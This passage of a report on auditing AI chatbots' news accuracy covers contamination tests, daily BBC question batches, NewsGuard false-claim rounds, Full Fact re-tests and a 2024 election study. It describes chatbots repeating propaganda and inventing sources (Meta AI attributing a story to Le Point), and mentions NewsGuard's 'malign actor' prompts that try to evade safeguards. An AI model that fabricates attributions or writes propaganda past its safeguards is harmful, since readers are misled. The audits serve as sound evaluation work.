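Excerpts usually help with unfamiliar text, because they give the model examples of its vocabulary and format. If the model has memorised the passage, it already produces many of the right tokens, and the excerpts are more likely to disturb it. The score is the share of changes that were for the worse:

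*contamination score = places made worse / (places made better + places made worse)*

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a small open model, Pythia-410M. In a patent from its training data, the excerpts helped at 2 places and hurt at 11, for a score of 11/13 = .85. In a patent from 2025, they helped at 10 places and hurt at 1, for a score of 1/11 = .09.

On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored a collection the model had trained on higher than one it hadn't about 95% of the time, compared with 73% for the best rival black-box method. A full test of 100 passages takes at most 3,200 queries (100 passages × 16 places × 2 versions), which is few enough for an independent auditor to run.

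The results on commercial models were poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reply as an assistant instead of continuing the passage, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of places, so Lau and colleagues call those results unreliable. The results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate text the models had probably seen from text from 2026. MMLU, an exam-style test that has circulated online since 2020, scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models. This is probably because strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that the excerpts change very few tokens.

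News auditors using this method would also need comparison text that the model has certainly not seen. If the model's cutoff is unknown, only stories published after its release would qualify. The method also tests for memory of particular wording, not knowledge of events. If a model learned about a flood from a local paper, testing it on the BBC report in the batch could miss this. Lau and colleagues themselves say that black-box evidence cannot prove that a developer trained on specific data.

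For most news audits, asking factual questions with search off is the more practical check. It tests whether the model has information about the event, whatever the source. An auditor running GPF-LIVENEWS could add two or three such questions to each story and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on older stories. If the model did equally well on both, the auditor would have little reason to treat the batch as new to the model.

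### A batch is fresh only once

An auditor who has finished a round can keep the batch or replace it. Keeping it holds the mix of news constant, but as the stories age, each new version of the model is more likely to have trained on them. If Braintrust's estimate also holds for later models, GPT models' scores on a kept batch would rise by about 12 points every three months when search is off. Ageing would also affect other measures, such as the benefit of adding search, which in the same experiment was about 45 points for the newest events but only about 24 for the oldest.

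This problem arises only when the model changes. An auditor can ask a frozen model the same questions for years if it predates the stories and has no search tool, but most auditors want to follow products that providers keep updating.

Replacing the batch keeps the stories fresh, but it also lets the mix of news topics affect scores again. With search on, the four models in Braintrust's run averaged 88.1% on sports questions and 74.6% on questions about disasters and accidents, whose death tolls and damage estimates often change. The best and worst models differed by only 5.6 points. If the share of disaster questions rose by 30 percentage points in a new batch and the share of sports questions fell by the same amount, the expected score would drop by about 4 points (0.30 × 13.5) with no change in any model.

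White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of the 1,000 questions in *LiveBench*, a general test that takes only some of its material from the news, each month, so that the whole test would turn over in roughly six months. They hold back the newest questions for a month, which stops developers from finding them online. Consecutive versions share about five-sixths of their questions, and an auditor can compare scores on those alone. After six full updates no shared questions remain, so a comparison over half a year has to go through the versions in between, which adds some error at each step.

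Gradually replacing tasks can also make the test harder. White and colleagues choose which tasks to replace based partly on their age and partly on how easy they are for current models. An unchanged model would therefore tend to score lower on each new version. On its *LiveBench* page, Epoch AI accordingly treats scores as comparable within a single release, where the tasks are fixed. ForecastBench, another forecasting test, instead adjusts scores for question difficulty.

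An auditor with enough money can run both a saved batch and a new one. Suppose a provider's new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on stories from last December but no higher on this week's, with search off throughout. The new model has probably learned December's news, and the auditor has no evidence that it is better at anything else.

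## Fourteen days of BBC questions: how much daily variation is chance

Suzgun and colleagues' breaking-news test lets us calculate how much a daily batch's mean score should vary from sampling noise alone. The chatbots' scores varied from day to day about as much as expected by chance, but the daily average hid a much larger difference between languages.

### 150 new questions a day

The test ran from 9 to 22 February 2026 and used stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own journalists, so the six sets of stories were not translations of one another.

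1. Each day a program collected the top 15 articles from each service.
2. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service, in the language of the articles. Each had five options, and the wrong ones included near-miss figures and details that belonged to someone else.
3. Six chatbots answered the same questions in parallel, using their providers' own search tools.
4. A program read the chosen letter from each answer. If it could not find one after three more tries, it counted the answer as wrong.

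This produced 150 questions a day, 2,100 in all, and 12,600 answers. Accuracy ranged from 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, Suzgun and colleagues advise caution about its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4. Sampling noise is another reason for caution, since the standard error of that difference is about 0.65 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

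Providers have since released newer models. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced one from Google on 18 November, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra under 17 November. The February ranking is therefore out of date, but the calculation of chance variation applies to any model.

### What chance alone predicts

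Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard deviation of a batch mean for *n* independent right-or-wrong questions, where *p* is the model's accuracy:

*standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

For Gemini 3 Flash this is √(.956 × .044 / 150) = .017, or 1.7 percentage points. The table compares each chatbot's figure with the batch spread Suzgun and colleagues reported over the 14 days.

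| Chatbot | Accuracy | Spread expected from chance (points) | Spread reported (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 1.7 | 1–2 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 1.8 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 2.0 | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 3.8 | – |

Chance predicts most of the daily variation, including nearly all of the difference between the top three chatbots, which Suzgun and colleagues describe as stable, and the next two, which they describe as more variable. In the formula, the product *p*(1 − *p*) grows as accuracy, *p*, falls towards 50%, so a weaker chatbot's scores will vary more than a stronger one's even if neither chatbot has changed.

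Claude's spread was 2.8 points, slightly larger than the 2.4 expected from chance. Subtracting the variances leaves √(2.8² − 2.4²), or about 1.4 points, for everything other than chance. But 14 days give only a rough estimate of a spread. If the true spread were 2.4, about 95% of two-week tests would produce a figure between 1.5 and 3.3, so chance alone could explain Claude's result.

The same roughness means that GPT-5's exact match with chance doesn't prove that the news had no effect. Its true spread could be as high as 4.7 points, which would allow for a sizeable effect. The average of all six chatbots gives a tighter estimate. They all answered the same questions, so a day of difficult news should lower their scores together. The daily average had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and chance would produce about 1.0 if the chatbots made their mistakes independently. Subtracting the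 variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. This probably still overstates the news effect, because some questions are hard for every chatbot on any day.

The results by language are similar. Across the 36 combinations of chatbot and language, each with 25 questions a day, the reported spreads average 5.6 points and the formula gives 5.8. The clearest exception is Gemini 3 Flash on US & Canada news, where the spread is 6.4 points and the formula gives 3.6. It made only about 12 mistakes there in two weeks, and if half of them fell on one day, that alone would produce a spread that large.

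The formula usually gives a minimum, because questions in a batch are rarely independent. Here 150 questions came from at most 90 articles, and a chatbot that can't find an article may miss every question about it. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the BBC test, the reported spreads are so close to the simple formula's values that grouping probably added little, perhaps because articles averaged fewer than two questions each.

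### How far apart two days must be

Suppose a chatbot with 90% accuracy scores lower on Tuesday than on Monday. Each day's score has a standard deviation of √(.9 × .1 / 150) = 2.4 points. The difference between two days has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 3.5 points. A conventional 5% test accepts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20, which requires 1.96 standard deviations:

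*1.96 × √2 × 2.45 = 6.8 points*

A fall from 140 correct answers to 130 would just miss this threshold. An auditor who compares every day with every other day over the fourteen days makes 91 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, an average of four or five differences would pass the threshold by chance.

Longer rounds can detect smaller changes. Comparing one week's 1,050 questions with the next week's lowers the threshold to 2.6 points, but the warning comes later.

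Comparing two chatbots on the same day is easier than comparing one chatbot on two days, because the auditor can pair the two chatbots' answers question by question. One chatbot's results on two news batches can't be paired, because the batches share no questions. Pairing removes the noise that comes from questions that are easy for both chatbots or hard for both. With Miller's formula for paired scores, a correlation of .5 between two chatbots at 90% accuracy would lower the threshold on 150 questions from 6.8 points to 4.8. Wang estimates that on the 164 problems of HumanEval, pairing lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and pairing combined with averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

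Suzgun and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where the chatbot allowed it. This makes answers more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make batch means steadier. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the variance between repeated answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is unchanged when each question is asked once.

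### The gap between languages

The average across all six services was 88.1%. Five were between 88.9% and 91.3%, and Hindi was at 79.3%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi.

| Chatbot | Hindi | Average of the other five | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 96.7% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 94.9% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 92.1% | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 96.9% | 10.9 |
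| GPT-5 | 75.4% | 86.9% | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 71.9% | 17.3 |

With 350 Hindi questions per chatbot, even the smaller gaps are about four standard errors wide, so chance is a poor explanation. The result also holds without the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that excluding it left an error rate of about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere.

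Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap without closing it. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the rest to search. One article in Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, while English-language sources put the share at 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. This may be partly because Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location.

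The daily average is a poor guide to a change that affects one language. Suppose a chatbot scores 80% in Hindi and 92% in the other languages, and an update to its search tool lowers the Hindi score by 12 points. The overall score falls by only 2 points, from 90% to 88%, which is below the 2.6-point threshold for comparing two weeks. For Hindi alone, with 175 questions a week, the threshold is 8.4 points, so the 12-point fall would exceed it. An auditor should split results by subgroup as well as by date.

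Testing each language separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If the auditor tests six languages at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Dividing the 5% by six keeps that chance near 5% and raises the Hindi threshold to 11.3 points, which the 12-point fall would still exceed.

Each service contributed the same number of questions, so the overall score did not shift with the mix of languages. Doubling the share of Hindi questions would have lowered it by about 1.8 points.

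Using only one type of question can also hide a gap in accuracy. For four of the days, Suzgun and colleagues replaced one fact in each US & Canada question with a false one and added a sixth option for rejecting the false claim. One question asked for Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name and referred to his death, although it was his father who had died. On these questions, Grok 4's accuracy fell from 96% to 70% and GPT-5's from 88% to 19%, little better than guessing. GPT-5's 69-point drop was much larger than the daily variation in its scores on these questions, which ranged from 12% to 28%. Chance could account for that variation, since the scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points and chance predicts 7.8 for 25 questions.

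### Fresh stories with old facts

Suzgun and colleagues also ran four chatbots on the US & Canada questions with search switched off. The chatbots scored between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. To get those scores by knowing some answers and guessing the rest at random, they would have needed to know between 39% and 51% of the answers.

The models could not have learned the February stories in training, since their stated training cutoffs were January 2025 or earlier and the newest model came out in December 2025. But a question about a new article may ask for an older fact. A story about the resignation of the mayor of Keçiören, a district of Ankara, led to a question about when Keçiören became a separate district. A retrospective on the television series *Dawson's Creek* led to one about its average audience some 20 years earlier. Earlier coverage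 may also have helped the models, as it did in Daily Oracle.

A story's date therefore shows that the article is new, but the auditor has to check the age of each answer separately.

A high score without search also makes a broken search tool harder to notice. Grok 4 got about 97% of the US & Canada questions right with search and 51% without. If search failed on one question in ten, Grok 4's expected score would fall by only 4.6 points. Even if scores fell that much in all six languages, the drop would be slightly too small to distinguish from chance when comparing two days of 150 questions each.

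### Multiple choice and a single publisher

The headline scores depend on giving the chatbots five answer options. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options, and had three language models grade the free answers. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The fall ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

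Suzgun and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same, but the scores on their project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 second on multiple-choice questions and fourth without the answer options. In the multiple-choice version, it led the next two chatbots by a single question, so one day of questions isn't enough to determine their order in either format.

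Free answers are closer to what users ask for, but they need larger batches. At 70% accuracy, two days of 150 questions each must differ by 10.4 points to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 6.8 points at 90% accuracy.

The other main limit is that every question and every correct answer came from the BBC. A chatbot could find a reliable source and still be marked wrong because that source gave a different figure. For example, the BBC reported 125 million viewers for the Super Bowl half-time show, but Gemini 3 Pro found several outlets that reported 135 million and chose that option. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 32.7% of the 1,497 errors they classified to such differences between sources. In another 38.8%, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough.

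The BBC is prominent and easy to find in ordinary search engines, which probably raised the scores, but it restricts automated copying by AI companies. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. If a provider signed a licensing deal with the BBC, its chatbot's score on this test could rise overnight without any change to the model's weights, while a test based on other publishers might show no improvement.

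## Recurring audits by newsrooms and fact-checkers

Suzgun and colleagues drew their questions from what the BBC published each day. NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead picks false claims that are spreading online and checks whether chatbots repeat them. Its audits run from July 2024 to May 2026, which is long enough to look for a trend.

### How NewsGuard runs a round

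The procedure below follows NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company's description of its method.

1. Analysts choose ten false claims from the company's database. The claims cover politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands.
2. They write three prompts for each claim. The "innocent user" asks about it neutrally, the "leading prompt" assumes it is true and asks for details, and the "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards.
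3. They put the 30 prompts to each of ten or eleven chatbots, which produces 300 or 330 answers.
4. They sort the answers into debunks, which refute the claim, non-responses, which neither refute nor repeat it, and misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely adds a caution counts as misinformation.

One claim from June 2025 was that China had secretly flown military aid to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether data from a flight-tracking website showed this, and six repeated the claim as fact (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025).

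A third of each score depends on the malign prompts, which test a chatbot's willingness to write propaganda more than its knowledge of the news. NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that propagandists use chatbots this way. But under its definitions, a chatbot that simply declines to write the propaganda has given a non-response, which counts as a failure.

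NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells similar tests to AI companies, licenses its database of false claims to them, and advertises that its testing cuts failures by two-thirds or more. High failure rates help sell both services. Licensing could also distort the scores, because a developer that licenses the database gets the pool from which NewsGuard draws its test claims.

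### Did false answers double?

In September 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating false claims almost twice as often as a year earlier. The rate rose from 18% in its *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) to 35% in its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

The table shows results from the rounds with comparable designs, as percentages of all answers. It leaves out January 2025, when NewsGuard tested in seven languages, and May 2025, when the claims came from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. The fail rate is the sum of false answers and non-responses, apart from rounding.

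| Round | False | Non-response | Debunk | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 49 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 38 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 54 | 46 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 56 | 44 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 38 | 62 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 58 | 42 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 58 | 42 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
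| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

NewsGuard then moved to quarterly rounds. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the false rate was just over 28%. The company tested 11 chatbots in May 2026, but readers have to register to see the results.

Between the two Augusts, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, while false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the fall in non-responses to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events now look them up, and some of what they find is propaganda. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

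The fail rate, meanwhile, fell from 49% to 35%. A headline could therefore report that errors doubled or that chatbots improved, depending on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Non-responses fell by 31 points and false answers rose by 17, so the chatbots did equally well in both rounds if a false answer does about 1.8 times as much harm as a non-response (31 ÷ 17), and got worse if it does more harm than that.

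A single fail rate can also stay the same while the answers change. The rate was 137 failures out of 330 in both March and April 2025, and NewsGuard concluded that there had been no overall progress. But April had nine fewer false answers and nine more non-responses.

Results also differ between chatbots, which averages don't show. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, and Perplexity in almost half, though Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Each chatbot was given only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% was three answers.

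### New claims every round

NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, so each monthly round uses different claims. Some months' claims are much easier to debunk than others, and NewsGuard has used this to explain its results. When the fail rate fell in September 2024, NewsGuard thought this was probably because several claims concerned unusually prominent topics and had been widely debunked. Talbot and Olson attributed the high false rate in June 2025 to a surge of breaking news, when reliable reports were scarce. Even established newspapers, including Britain's *The Telegraph*, had repeated the story about the Chinese planes, so a chatbot could get it wrong by relying on a normally reputable source.

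The comparison between the Augusts also starts from one of the two lowest false rates in the series. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 instead shows a fall from 30% to 20%. NewsGuard's explanation about web search can't account for the jump from 20% to 35% in August 2025, because non-responses had already fallen to 5%.

It is possible to estimate how far the choice of claims could move the scores. Across the 11 rounds in the table, the false rate averages 27% and has a batch spread of 7.0 points. If all 300 answers were independent, chance would produce a spread of only 2.6. But 30 of those answers concern the same claim, and a claim that fools one chatbot is likely to fool others. The usual adjustment for such groups is

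*variance of the batch mean = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

where *p* is the false rate, *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per claim and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same claim. With *m* = 30, a correlation of .22 is enough to produce the whole spread of 7.0 points, with no change in any chatbot. NewsGuard would have to publish its results claim by claim for anyone to measure the true correlation, but .22 is not a demanding figure when chatbots search the same web.

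With a spread of 7.0 points, two rounds would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (1.96 × √2 × 7.0). The 17-point rise between the two Augusts is smaller than that. This threshold is slightly too strict because the spread includes any real changes in the chatbots, but the rise is still weak evidence on its own.

Averaging several rounds gives a better test. The next table compares the six rounds from 2024 with the five from 2025.

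| | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 26% | 29% | +2 points | 0.5 |
| Non-response | 24% | 8% | −15 points | 4.7 |
| Debunk | 50% | 63% | +13 points | 2.7 |

Non-responses clearly trended downward. Debunks probably rose, although an easier set of claims in 2025 could explain part of the increase. There is no good evidence that false answers became more common, and the January 2026 figure of just over 28% is close to the series average. On these figures, chatbots that stopped declining questions mostly gave correct answers instead.

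### Asking before and after a fact-check

Using similar claims each month would not be enough to make rounds comparable, because a claim gets easier for models to judge as corrections appear. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, measured this effect in a test it reported in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards.

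Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication, some covering several chatbots, and six from after. In five of those six, a chatbot repeated its earlier mistake. In the other, Grok no longer attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was mayor.

Chatbots that search the web turn a question into search queries and write their answer from the pages they find. While a false claim is new, many of those pages may repeat it. Once a fact-checker publishes an article about the claim, the search can find that article, and the same model can give a correct answer without any change to its weights. Grok did this with a fake picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning, and one Gemini model did it with a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. Both referred to Full Fact's articles in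 their new answers. Every chatbot that had mistaken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one also corrected itself.

Corrections don't always work. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to treat an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Some improvements may also have had other causes, since Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it asked about twice without publishing anything about them. Other outlets may have debunked a claim in the meantime, or a chatbot may have given a different answer by chance. Full Fact's article is the most likely cause of an improvement when the chatbot cited it.

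OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the test used outdated Gemini models, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. But Google retried them after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

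An audit's scores depend partly on the delay between a claim's appearance and the test. If NewsGuard tested one month's claims after three days and the next month's after three weeks, scores could improve without any change to the chatbots. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots will find new debunks. Corrections may also reach models through training, which changes the model itself, unlike a new search result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve answers about false claims.

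### A milder test of state propaganda

NPR, the US public radio network, ran a test with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

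NPR scored the answers itself, using NewsGuard's fact-checks. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately in the body, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

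NPR's result is better than NewsGuard's 2025 average of 63% debunks, but NPR's test was easier. It had no malign prompts, and some of the stories were months old, which gave fact-checkers time to respond. NPR tested only the six most popular chatbots in the US, while NewsGuard's quarterly rounds include smaller products such as Pi and You.com. NewsGuard's July 2025 round had already reached 75%, so the NPR figure is not evidence of an improvement.

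NPR's more useful addition was a comparison with ordinary search, which checked whether the first page of results had any relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood. The search results failed to challenge the false stories more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above the results. If an auditor repeated this comparison every round, and search and chatbots both got worse in the same month, that would suggest the claims were harder or there was more misinformation online.

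Publishing the failures also changed the products. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google said it had already updated some responses. An auditor who reused those queries would find fewer failures even if the summaries were no better on other claims.

### Broadcasters' ratings of everyday news answers

Public broadcasters have had journalists judge chatbots' answers to ordinary news questions. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, its journalists reviewed four assistants' answers to 100 questions. Tech.co reported that about half of the answers had significant issues. Some were out of date. According to DIGIT, ChatGPT gave an answer in which Rishi Sunak was still prime minister, and reviewers found that more than 10% of Copilot's answers contained opinions it had added.

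The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC led a larger study that October. Journalists from 22 broadcasters, working in 14 languages, rated about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reported that about 45% of the answers had problems. According to Popular Information, 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's had serious sourcing problems. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

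The fall from about half to 45% is weak evidence for TechSpot's claim that chatbots are becoming more accurate, because the second study used different questions and added many more countries, languages and reviewers. In both studies, the reviewers worked for news organisations with a stake in how chatbots use their reporting. Commenting on the first study, The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes.

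Full Fact has since started a series with fixed questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One criterion was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time. Some chatbots presented old information as current after a policy or figure had changed. An auditor using fixed questions therefore has to update the answer key when the facts change, or they will mark correct answers wrong.

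## The 2024 US election study: the same questions almost every day

Full Fact's daily series used repeated questions, identical prompts asked in every round. A much larger audit of the same kind tracked 12 models through the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier comparison of GPT-4 on two dates in 2023 had already shown that changes in results on repeated questions are easy to misread.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

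*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four kinds of task. The result that drew the most attention came from 500 questions about whether a number is prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, a change that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

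All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. They interpreted this as a change in GPT-4's usual guess rather than a loss of ability.

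Their argument depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, the long first stage of training, which costs too much to repeat. Developers then shape its behaviour by fine-tuning, a shorter stage that they repeat regularly. An update can therefore change a model's answers to a prompt without removing the ability. The prime-number prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version wrote 821 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, often just "No". A different prompt might have made the June version reason step by step again.

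The coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and on this balanced set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June versions. If its scores on the primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70% of the composites right, since (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84. The June version got nearly all of them right, but only because it called almost every number composite. So the March version could tell many composites from primes, which is better than Narayanan and Kapoor had found. The difference may be due to the choice of numbers, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a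 factor below 30, including all the even numbers, which are easy to spot from the last digit.

The balanced test is therefore evidence that performance on this prompt fell, but by much less than the first result suggested. It can't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability. Both versions are long obsolete, but an auditor could make the same mistake today with any yes-or-no test whose correct answers are all the same.

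### From two dates to every day

Two measurements can show that answers changed, but not when, or whether they changed all at once. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from 5 March 2023. OpenAI updated this endpoint without changing its name. The questions asked for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. One score was the share of words in each answer that also appeared in a reference answer.

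| Period in 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|
| 5–23 March | .2816 |
| 24 March–9 May | .2965 |
| 10 May–27 June | .2960 |
| 28 June–14 August | .2457 |
| 15 August–2 October | .2457 |

The score jumped twice and was otherwise almost flat. To compare two periods, Tu and colleagues divided the difference between their averages by its standard error:

*z = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the daily scores and *n* is the number of days. The March jump was 17 standard errors and the June jump was 142, while the other neighbouring periods differed by about one standard error or less. A sudden, lasting shift is called a step change, and one would expect it when a provider replaces the model behind an endpoint. The direction of the step is harder to interpret, because an answer can share fewer words with the reference and still be just as good.

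### How the election study worked

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the audit reported in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

1. They wrote 573 questions about the election.
2. They put each question in 22 wordings. One was the plain question, 11 added an identity such as "I am a Democrat", and 10 added a request such as "Please cite your sources." This made 12,606 prompts, to which they added 32 questions unrelated to the election.
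3. A program sent the prompts to the models almost every day. To save money, it sent the unrelated questions, and those about the models' own policies, once a week.
4. The program asked for answers of no more than 100 words and cut them off after 128 tokens.

The project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

The questions fell into three types, so that the researchers could tell changes in the models from developments in the campaign.

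| Type | Number | Example | Possible causes of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not depend on events | 158 | What is the Electoral College? | The system |
| May depend on events | 415 | Which candidate do voters trust most on the economy? | The system or the campaign |
| Baseline | 32 | Maths and medical questions from existing tests | The system, but not its election safeguards |

Cen and colleagues call the first two types endogenous and exogenous. The distinction matters most for models that can search the web. Eight of the 12 models were offline, so a debate or a nomination could not affect their answers unless the provider changed something. One model, from Perplexity, came with web search. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro that the researchers connected to Google search, and these models also ran offline. If GPT-4o changed its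 answers about the candidates after a debate, the most likely cause would be the news if only the searching version changed, and the model itself if both versions did.

The 128-token limit weakened this comparison. The searching models often began by summarising the question and reached the limit before answering it, which made their answers look alike from day to day whatever was happening in the campaign. Around 11–12 October, the answers from the searching version of GPT-4o shifted on both types of election question. Cen and colleagues found more incomplete answers around then, which could explain the shift.

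The researchers queried the models through APIs because consumer chatbots limited the number of questions and could carry information over from earlier chats. The results may therefore differ from what voters saw in the apps.

### Measuring change in free text

Most of the questions have no single right answer, so Cen and colleagues measured how much the answers moved. As in the GPF-LIVENEWS check, a sentence encoder turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each model and question, the researchers averaged the embeddings over the whole study and calculated the distance of each day's answer from that average:

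*distance on day t = 1 − cos(embedding on day t, average embedding)*

They then averaged the distances over all the questions in a category, using only the plain wording.

This measure can detect a change, but the size of a step depends on its date. Suppose a model gives one answer until a certain day and another answer from then on, and the cosine between the two is .90. The average is closer to whichever answer lasted longer. For a study of 113 days, the formula gives these distances:

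| Date of the change | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | .040 | .014 |
| 18 September | .025 | .026 |
| 24 September | .020 | .032 |
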